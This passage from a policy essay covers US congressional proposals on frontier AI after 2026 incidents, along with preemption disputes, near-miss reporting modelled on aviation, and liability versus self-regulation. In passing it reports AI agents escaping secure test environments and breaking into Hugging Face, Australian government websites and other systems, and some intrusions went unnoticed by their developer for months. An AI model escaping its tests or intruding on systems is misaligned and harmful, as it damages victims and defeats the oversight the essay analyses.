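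Paul's reason was partly procedural. He told reporters that senators should debate the rules and hear from people in the industry before regulating it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). His concern was reasonable, since a law passed without enough detail can be as weak as the Steamboat Act of 1838. But Kennedy said he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act on AI. If he was right, waiting for hearings could delay regulation indefinitely.

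On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would set up an AI safety board and was separate from the bill he had introduced in July. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The same day, President Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House.

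The Senate talks had already stalled before the accord, though the accord may have made a law seem less urgent. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of the accord that Cruz and Klobuchar had no agreement. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until the short session after the election.

### Which proposals answer an incident?

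The incidents' influence is easier to see in proposals that changed afterward. Earlier in 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, cosponsored a bill on voluntary testing standards. Her October framework calls for mandatory standards, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits. The framework cites the danger of agents "escaping secure testing environments", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

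The November version of the FRONTIER Act also contains changes that fit the summer's events. According to Trahan's announcement of the summary, carried by Targeted News Service on November 19, the new version would also require companies to report near misses, have the government assign evaluators and let the government order corrections. It would keep stronger state laws, which the July version would have displaced.

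| Provision | First appeared | Which incident it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to models before release | Before the break-in was public, in the June executive order (voluntary) | None, since OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | New York's law, before the break-in | Hugging Face, if it counts as a loss of control |
| Standards on agents escaping from tests | October, in Cantwell's framework | OpenAI's and Anthropic's intrusions |
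| Reports of near misses | November, in the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's three warnings before the attack |
| Evaluators assigned by the government | November, in the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's control over which dates outside investigators could examine |
| Orders to correct a problem | November, in the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's decision to restart its tests after the July 4 outage |

A change that fits an incident may not have been caused by it. A Republican had already introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and researchers had been asking for near-miss reports and independent audits for years. But the timing suggests that the incidents made these ideas easier to add to a bill that already had supporters from both parties.

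The power to order corrections could matter most. In the July version, the government could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's warnings in May and June probably wouldn't have met that threshold. An order to fix the monitoring or keep the tests offline would have been more realistic than a suspension, and much less costly to the company.

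### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law, is probably the hardest issue to settle, because a clause that wins some votes for a federal bill loses others. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a pause on state AI laws from a tax bill. The pause had been a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act included a narrower measure, a three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

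The July bill was narrower still. It would have overridden state rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, including the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and enforced their general laws. Their attorneys general could also have chosen to receive incident reports and sue under the federal law.

Supporters of preemption reasonably worry that companies can't sensibly follow a different rule in every state, but this was a fairly small problem for frontier safety in 2026 because New York had just amended its law to match California's. The July bill would have set stronger national rules than California's. Its opponents' better argument was that states had passed the first American laws on frontier AI while Congress passed nothing, and preemption would stop states from responding to the next problem if Congress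 was slow again.

Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal proposal so far but would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad. The November version would keep stronger state laws, which removes that objection, but the bill may lose support from people who want a single national standard. Cruz has said that a federal standard needs to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

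### Other obstacles in Congress

Several congressional committees can claim jurisdiction over this legislation. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two of them (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, while Warner is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee. The FRONTIER Act gives most of the work to the Commerce Department, whereas Warner's July bill relies partly on the National Security Agency and Lieu's gives emergency powers to Homeland Security. The choice of agency helps determine which committee will supervise it, so legislators who agree on the danger can still have reasons to prefer their own bills. Cantwell wasn't part of Thune's negotiations, even though she is the senior Democrat on the committee that would probably handle the result.

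Opponents of regulation also cite competition with China. On September 14, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that China would do nothing to hold back its own AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasts until after the election. The argument has some force against a rule that delays releases for months, but it is much weaker against incident reports, which take little time and could help American companies avoid one another's mistakes.

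Companies have lobbied for federal rules as well as against state ones. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that on June 2 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois measures and preempt state law. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers. A law like the one OpenAI proposed would give companies a single set of rules, most of which they could already meet.

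By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to senators on September 16 to ask for binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. They also asked senators to preserve stronger state laws. Their letter cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". The November version of the FRONTIER Act moved closer to their requests on audits and state laws, but this doesn't show that the letter caused the change.

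Most Senate bills also need 60 votes, so neither party can easily pass a law on its own. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent a letter asking for a vote on their bill for a federal testing program, citing agents hacking into public websites. The letter shows that the incidents brought some members of the two parties together, but the senators didn't get a vote before the recess.

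### Steps outside Congress

States can act without Congress by enforcing laws they already have, and Florida's attorney general has taken OpenAI to court. A judgment against the company wouldn't set rules for its rivals, though it would bind OpenAI itself. The state laws written for frontier developers all date from before the break-in became public.

Abroad, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI on September 22. Such statements can help governments agree on a problem, but they impose no duties on companies. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI can assess the evidence but can't regulate anyone. The strongest new power over developers took effect on August 2, when the European Commission became able to fine them, but the EU had set that date long before the attack.

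A British parliamentary committee on human rights called for an independent AI oversight body with a basis in law. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the committee was responding mainly to deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, not to agents.

India's debate dealt more directly with the agent incidents. The country's November 2025 guidelines rely mostly on existing laws, and the government sees no reason to slow down. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works for an AI testing company and wants a regulator that can investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs another technology company, would keep rules for model developers voluntary for now because Indian firms mostly use models built elsewhere. He would make rules binding where companies use AI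 for decisions such as hiring, credit and insurance.

Mangalwedhe's approach suits harms that happen where people use a product. It is less suited to agents that escape from a test in another country, as happened when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites. India could require foreign developers to report such incidents, but inspecting a laboratory in California would be harder.

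### How long Congress has taken so far

By December 5, nearly 21 weeks had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. That is longer than Congress took to pass the Steamboat Act after the Moselle explosion (about 10 weeks) or its two radio laws after the Titanic sank (14 and 17 weeks). Congress passed a drug law about eight months after the elixir deaths, and the Federal Aviation Act 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. The same intervals after the Hugging Face attack would end in mid-March 2027 and September 2028.

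These comparisons make Congress look slower than it probably is, because each of those disasters killed people and the Hugging Face break-in did not. The Equifax breach is a closer match, and Congress never passed a general data security law after it. The bills behind the fastest laws were also well advanced when the disasters happened, while in September 2026 the Senate's negotiators were still arguing about what their AI bill should contain.

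Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January. The revised FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. Cantwell's framework could become one or more bills, and the SAFE AI Act exists as an outline. Before the election, Lieu suggested a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats retook the House. The Democrats' midterm victory gives these proposals a better chance of a hearing, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

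## Is waiting for harm a sound way to learn what the rules should be?

Congress's delay since July would be easier to defend if waiting led to better rules. Waiting sometimes might, because people who write a rule early have to guess what will go wrong. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, in which officials impose a solution before they understand the problem or know that one exists. He accepts that some regulation will be necessary, but wants evidence that the problem is real and that the remedy works.

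The law that made a man with a red flag walk ahead of every motor car is a standard example of a bad guess. According to AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), regulators were thinking of runaway horses. The rule held cars to walking pace, which took away their main advantage and gave people on the street no reason to learn how to behave around faster traffic.

California's SB 53 gives this argument some support. Legislators had to imagine future incidents, and the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold they chose. They would probably have written a different definition if they had seen the break-in first, though bargaining over the bill also narrowed the reporting duty.

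An early rule can also make companies keep using an outdated technology. If Congress required a face scan for every purchase an agent makes, companies might still have to use face scans long after someone invented a better check.

Compliance costs tend to hit small firms hardest. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts, and found that its direct costs fell disproportionately on smaller companies. That law followed a scandal, so waiting for harm doesn't remove the problem. But an early rule may do more lasting damage if it keeps out new competitors while a market is still forming.

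### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting is a problem because the technology keeps changing in the meantime. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, wrote in a 1980 book: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, 2018). By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is hard.

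Collingridge thought prediction would usually fail but control was still possible, so he advised people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling add in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted to keep several technical options open, for example by building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

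Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He also thinks that what people know about most technologies falls between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Someone in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car.

AI agents seem to be in that middle position. Six months before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, Singapore's guidance advised limiting what agents could reach, so at least one important hazard was foreseeable. Agents are also becoming harder to change. Once thousands of products connect through a shared protocol, adding an identity check may require every maker to update its product.

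### The cost of waiting, in numbers

Suppose a safety rule works perfectly and costs 10, in any unit, and the hazard it addresses is real with probability 0.1. Without the rule, a real hazard causes a loss L once, and the government then adopts the rule.

Acting now costs 10 whether or not the hazard is real. Waiting costs nothing if it isn't, and L plus 10 if it is. The average cost of waiting is therefore:

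0.1 × L + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1L + 1

This is less than 10 only if L is below 90. Waiting is the better choice with a loss of 50, when the average is 6, but not with a loss of 500, when the average is 51.

The arguments above change the break-even point. If an early rule has a 50% chance of addressing the right problem, and a failure means suffering the loss and then paying for a second rule, waiting is cheaper for any loss below 190. If instead Collingridge is right and a late rule costs 40 rather than 10, waiting is cheaper only for losses below 60.

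Waiting costs much more when the loss can't be undone. Suppose an accident causes damage of 20 a year. If someone repairs it after a year, L is 20 and waiting costs 3. If the damage lasts 30 years, L is 600 (ignoring any discount for later years) and waiting costs 61. After human extinction, nobody would be left to adopt the rule. Broughel would give priority to existential risks when "the danger is shown to be of sufficient magnitude". That condition is reasonable if tests or near misses can reveal the danger, but not if only the disaster itself can.

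Rules can also be hard to undo. A rule that costs 10 a year and stays in force for eight years, even if it turns out to be useless, costs 80 in total. Waiting is then cheaper for any loss below 720, assuming a later rule would also last eight years.

If the probability is also unknown, one can instead calculate how likely the hazard must be for acting to be worthwhile. With the original costs, that threshold is 10 divided by (L + 10), which is 20% for a loss of 40 and 1% for a loss of 990. If experts' estimates range from 2% to 30%, they should all support the rule when the loss is 990, but only those with estimates above 20% should support it when the loss is 40.

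Someone who refuses to estimate the probability could compare the worst mistakes instead. Acting needlessly wastes 10, while waiting wrongly loses L more than acting would have. To avoid the larger regret, they would act whenever L was above 10. This standard is very cautious and could justify a rule against almost any imaginable catastrophe. Broughel warns against this kind of trap, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides everything else.

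### Are rules made in a crisis any good?

The calculation assumes that the government adopts the right rule after a harm. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that after financial crises it usually doesn't. Her main example is Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom.

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examines four of the Act's provisions, including a requirement for independent audit committees and limits on the consulting work auditors can do for their clients. Reformers had been promoting these two ideas long before Enron failed. Existing research suggested that the four provisions would do little for investors, but Congress overlooked or ignored it. The legislation sat in committee for months until the WorldCom scandal broke, shortly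 before an election.

The steamboat and radio laws passed quickly because bills were nearly ready, but a ready bill may have little to do with what just went wrong. Legislators can revise such a bill to address the harm, as they did in 1938 when they added a safety check to the drug bill after the elixir deaths.

Laws passed after a crisis are also slow to improve. Romano notes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that an outside auditor vouch for their internal controls. Dodd-Frank, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required agencies to write 400 rules. After a year, they had missed 104 deadlines.

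But Romano's evidence also suggests that calm deliberation isn't enough. Bank regulators spent about six years negotiating the Basel II agreement on how much capital banks must hold, and they had no crisis in their own banks that required them to hurry. Romano thinks the Basel agreements made the 2008 crisis worse by encouraging banks around the world to hold the same mortgage assets.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, replies that a crisis is often the only time when ordinary investors can win against the better-organized financial industry. Once the crisis passes, enforcement weakens and Congress starts to cut the law back, a pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that laws passed after a crisis contain flaws, but he thinks the flaws are usually removed quickly, so the greater danger is that the useful parts will be removed too.

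Evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't settle the argument. Coates and Srinivasan found that financial reporting seemed to improve, and that costs fell after regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007. But research on whether the Act caused the improvement was weak, and they could not say whether its benefits exceeded its costs. *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (Coates, 2025) cites a 2005 survey in which 83% of large companies' finance chiefs agreed that the Act had raised investor confidence, but only 33% agreed that it had reduced fraud.

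Romano's 2005 article didn't evaluate what may be the Act's most useful part, a new board that inspects audit firms. Before 2002, the body that oversaw these firms was part-time and dominated by them. Coates says there is "no serious debate" that the board has improved auditing, though he has advised it. California's legislators passed SB 53 without a crisis, but they gave up independent checking to do it. A crisis can therefore make a strong law possible, even though it may also lead to a careless one.

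Romano proposes that crisis laws lapse after five or six years unless Congress votes to keep them. To prevent a token review, each law would state in advance how to judge its success. A panel of independent experts would recommend keeping, changing or repealing the law, and their recommendation would go to a vote automatically if committees failed to act. She also wants regulators to have the power to grant exemptions and try different approaches.

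In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed laws that made agencies justify their continued existence. Romano reports that the resulting reviews were successful on balance, but the evidence is limited and mostly qualitative, and many states lost interest because of the time and cost.

Coffee fears that the industry would control the review. Romano answers that public hearings are harder to control than an agency's private dealings with the companies it regulates. For AI, a bigger worry may be that a useful rule would expire only because Congress was deadlocked. A required review without automatic expiry would avoid that, but it would also make it easier to leave a bad rule in place. The NIH rules on recombinant DNA had no expiry date, but NIH loosened them within three years because it had a regular procedure for changing them.

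### How aviation learns from near misses

People can sometimes learn what a rule should be before harm occurs. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport in northern Virginia hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines never heard about it, according to the National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. United had also told the FAA, but AOPA, a pilots' association, reports that the agency said it didn't know what to do with the information.

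In 1975 the FAA invited people to report such events, but after six months it had received none. Pilots had reason to hesitate, because the FAA could suspend their licenses. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* says the FAA recognized this and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the system instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

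Anyone can send a report, though most come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and other aviation workers. NASA removes the names and returns the slip that identifies the sender, stamped as proof of the report, without keeping a copy. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency may still find that the person broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a license if:

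- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names included. For all other reports, the FAA doesn't see who filed them, and it says NASA has never breached that confidentiality.

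NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in total. When a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. It sent more than 6,200 alerts in the first 40 years, on problems such as a faulty autopilot part and confusing taxiway signs. These figures don't measure how many accidents were prevented, and a rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people are more willing to report.

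Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Boeing Center for Aviation and Aerospace Safety notes that investigators soon pointed to unusually many earlier close calls in the area.

Even an imperfect reporting system can be worth having. In the earlier example, suppose a system costs 1 and reveals half of real hazards before they do damage. The government then adopts the rule in time for those hazards and after the loss for the others, so the average cost is 2 + 0.05L.

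| Loss if the hazard is real | Act now | Wait for harm | Watch for near misses | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | Wait |
| 50 | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | Watch |
| 150 | 10 | 16 | 9.5 | Watch |
| 500 | 10 | 51 | 27 | Act now |

Watching is the best option for losses between 20 and 160. Above that, it is better to adopt the rule now because the risk of missing the warning is too great.

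### Would this work for AI agents?

A neutral body like NASA could collect reports about AI agents from employees, contractors and website owners, remove identifying details, and warn every developer about shared problems. An early warning about live internet connections in tests might have helped several companies in 2026. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes a variation that AI companies could also copy, in which airlines run their own programs and the FAA gives limited immunity to pilots who report to those programs.

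The biggest difference is that a pilot usually knows about a near miss because she was there. When an agent does something dangerous, there may be no human witness, and the evidence is in logs that the developer controls. No employee could have reported Anthropic's first intrusions in April, because the company didn't find them until it searched its records in July. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that this kind of secrecy leaves safety checks largely to the companies themselves and the evaluators they hire. A reporting system for agents would also need to require developers to keep and search their logs, and probably give outsiders the right to check the search. The incident reporting laws in force in 2026 did little of this.

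Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but three companies' models run most agents, so a useful description of an incident might reveal whose agent it was.

Immunity also appeals only to those who would otherwise face a serious penalty. A pilot can lose her license, but an AI company in California faces a fairly small fine, and none for most near misses. Even if penalties were larger, the FAA's terms would need changes. A company that saw an alarm and let a test continue, as OpenAI did in June, would struggle to call the result inadvertent. A limit of one violation in five years may be fair for a pilot, but a company running millions of agents could reach it in a week.

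Near misses are most useful for learning about hazards that recur, like the instruction that two crews misunderstood within six weeks. A new AI model may fail in ways that its predecessors never did, so the old model's clean record is weak evidence that the new one is safe. Tests before release can provide some of the missing evidence, provided the tests themselves are safe.

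## Should companies, governments or both write the rules?

Near-miss reports can show what a rule should cover, but someone still has to write it and punish those who ignore it. One alternative is to write no rule in advance and let courts make firms pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four criteria for choosing between this approach and regulation:

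- who knows more about the risk, the firm or the public authority;
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm;
- whether anyone would sue it;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage when a firm knows more than the regulator, because the firm can choose its own precautions better. But liability works badly if the firm can't pay or nobody sues. Regulation tends to cost more to run, because inspectors have to visit careful firms as well as careless ones, while courts act only after harm.

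### Shavell's criteria applied to AI agents

Frontier developers know far more about their models than any government does. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it. Outsiders can't do this with a model that a company keeps secret, and academics can't afford to build their own. Developers' greater knowledge favors liability, but less than it seems to, because Anthropic didn't know about its own agents' intrusions for months. Some hazards also take little expertise to regulate. For example, an official can require hacking tests to stay offline without understanding neural networks.

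Most large AI companies could pay for the losses from a wrongly booked hotel or a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. One large claim could bankrupt a start-up that builds agents on another company's model. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) expects even frontier developers to be "judgment-proof" after a catastrophe, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe.

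Liability does worst on the third criterion. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion, and people don't sue over harm they haven't noticed. A victim who does notice has to work out whom to sue. Hadfield notes that a corporation must register a name and address for legal papers, but there is no such register for AI agents. She proposes one that would link each agent to someone answerable for it. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so a government could shut an agent out of the market by revoking its registration. This would help the hotel with the unwanted booking more than it would help Hugging Face, because an agent can break into a system without showing its registration.

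The cost of regulation depends on which firms it covers. Inspecting a dozen frontier developers would cost little compared with what they spend on a single model, but inspecting every business that builds an agent would be an enormous job. The four criteria therefore favor rules for frontier developers, and liability for most everyday errors made by products built on their models.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell's companion paper, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Suppose a regulator can't tell which of two firms has the riskier agent. A basic precaution costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of harm at the safer firm and $20 million at the riskier one. An extra precaution costs $12 million and prevents another $5 million of harm at the safer firm and $40 million at the riskier one. Victims recover only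 40% of their losses in court.

| Approach | Safer firm's precautions | Riskier firm's precautions | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | None | Both | $43 million |
| A rule requiring both precautions | Both | Both | $41 million |
| A rule requiring the basic one, plus lawsuits | Basic | Both | $48 million |
| A rule requiring the basic one, with immunity from lawsuits | Basic | Basic | $20 million |

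Combining a rule with the threat of lawsuits works best because the rule makes the safer firm take the basic precaution, while the threat leads the riskier firm to do more. Immunity removes that threat, which is a reason to be wary of proposals that reward compliance with legal protection. One example is California's SB 813, which Thomas says would give liability benefits to companies that licensed private organizations verify.

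### The case for industry-led rules

City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, argues that self-regulation offers "the best prospect for sensible measures". Supporters can point to companies' knowledge and speed. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* warns that a government safety standard might be irrelevant within months. It adds that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive.

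Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body relies on the industry's expertise without leaving everything to the companies. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), AI companies would pay for the body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model sold in the United States.

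The strongest reply is that the industry might capture such a body, which would then serve the companies it was supposed to police. ARI says those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". FINRA, the brokers' regulator, is an example of how this can happen even under a government supervisor. Kahn reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but used it on none in the first year. A consulting firm identified at least 13 candidates from public information, though it advises law firms that bring securities cases and so has some interest in finding fault.

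Industries capture public agencies too. Hadfield's examples include campaign money, officials who move into industry jobs, and agencies that lack the expertise to challenge companies' claims. Large companies can also benefit from strict rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would keep few competitors out. This argument is convincing for frontier developers, but it doesn't cover much smaller companies, such as a five-person firm that builds a booking agent.

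A voluntary system also can't stop a company from leaving. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (2026) points out that companies "can walk away at any time" from the existing arrangement for government testing.

### The case for binding government standards

Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued for enforceable standards since well before the 2026 incidents. In a 2024 Brookings article, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, he and Blair Levin predicted a "race to the bottom" without uniform standards. They proposed a supervised process for developing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuing checks on compliance, but they didn't want officials to write every detail.

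In September, Wheeler (2026) argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by Brookings in October, he criticized the White House accord for letting companies define the scope of their own oversight. Some in the industry agree that government should have the final say. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day.

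Governments can also reach companies that refuse to join, including foreign ones, by making compliance a condition of selling in their market. Kahn notes that this wouldn't stop another country from building a dangerous model for its own military. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent for wider cooperation. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which damages its access to financial markets. But common standards can also spread the same mistake across countries, as Romano believes the Basel banking agreements did before 2008.

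The best reply to Wheeler is that the American government isn't ready to do this work. Third Way, which supports compulsory vetting, says the government's AI testing center has a budget of only $15 million. Kahn reports that the center's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Rules against hiring from the industry can reduce regulatory capture, but they exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

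The risk of rules going out of date is a stronger objection to making government standards detailed than to making them binding. A law that named today's best tests could soon be outdated, but a duty to run hacking tests offline and to tell anyone whose systems an agent has entered would last much longer.

### The case for relying on existing law

Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, separates regulating AI's uses from regulating its development. He considers regulating development much harder because researchers publish their methods, anyone can buy computing power, and no single country can limit which abilities exist. Google takes a partly similar position in Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. It would adapt existing laws for widely used applications but have a federally overseen industry body set standards for frontier models.

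Courts may also be able to adapt existing tests to new machines. Brookings' *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (2025) suggests asking whether a reasonable human driver could have avoided a crash. A court could likewise ask whether a reasonable human assistant would have made the same hotel booking as an AI agent. But the article recommends stronger regulation alongside liability.

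Rules that cover only how AI is used do little to address harm during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Computer crime law may still apply, but only after the damage is done.

Another question is who pays when an agent causes harm. A 2024 article from CEPA, a think tank, compared rules that cover only the businesses using AI to rules that cover drivers but not carmakers. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Delta's flights that year, Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, while CrowdStrike, according to the article, was likely to escape legal responsibility. A hotel chain that runs an agent on another company's model could similarly face investigations and lawsuits over a fault in that model.

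### Penalties that escalate

These positions can be combined. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe how companies and regulators can share the work. A regulator begins with advice and persuasion. If a firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator imposes increasingly severe penalties, from a warning letter to a fine, criminal charges, suspension of the firm's license and finally its loss. If the firm improves, the regulator returns to milder measures. Most cases should end with persuasion or a light penalty, but only because firms believe that the regulator will impose heavier ones if it has to.

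American AI policy in mid-2026 had few enforcement options between California's small fines and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The main weakness of gradually escalating enforcement is that it gives firms chances to improve, so it suits repeated small failures better than a first failure that could be a disaster.

### Plans that firms write and regulators enforce

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation, in which the law requires each firm to identify what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it, monitor the results and keep revising the plan. Regulators or outside auditors inspect the plan and the records, and the regulator penalizes firms that don't comply. Each firm uses its own knowledge to write the plan, but planning is mandatory.

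Coglianese and Crum cite research linking rules that require companies to manage their own risks, with a regulator overseeing them, to less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. Responsible Care also had chemical companies manage their own risks, but without a regulator, and it doesn't seem to have cut pollution. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that enforcement matters more than companies' plans for managing risk.

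An outside reviewer might also notice what a firm has overlooked. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark street in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but didn't correctly identify her, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum think a reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. They also warn that firms may "go through the motions" and produce plans that nobody follows, which is why the audits matter. California's SB 53 resembles this design but doesn't require an audit.

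### An industry body under a public agency

Thomas proposes supervised self-regulation for AI, modeled on FINRA. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join an industry body that writes the rules. Thomas would build that body from the Frontier Model Forum. When he wrote in April 2026, every major American developer except xAI was a member of the Forum.

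Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Safety researchers on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules. The agency would have to decide on major rules within months. Small changes, such as an updated test, would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. The body could fine a company, suspend its model or, in extreme cases, ban it from operating. The agency could act itself if the body failed to.

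Industry and government already share responsibility for the reliability rules of the US electricity grid. An industry association drafts and enforces the rules, and a federal commission approves them. Congress put the commission in charge after blackouts in 2003, according to CEPA. The association was decades old by then, but Congress gave its standards legal force only after the blackouts.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, argues that self-regulation with government power held in reserve tends not to last. In the 1930s, the head of the SEC wanted the government to keep a "shotgun" behind the door and hope never to use it. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation fell short, and the agency has since become closely involved in brokers' rules. The Constitution also requires close public supervision of any private body that can shut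 a company out of its market, and that supervision brings the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Frazier would prefer several specialized bodies under different agencies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology. They could set standards and run tests, while government kept the power to punish or to review penalties before they took effect. This would bring more expertise to each risk. But companies might look for the most lenient body, so he also wants a common federal minimum.

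Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest another protection against capture, which is to have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe. Agreements would link multiyear funding with access to the companies' models, including unreleased ones, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

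### Private regulators with a government license

Hadfield, who developed the idea with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would create a market for regulation:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which compete for customers.
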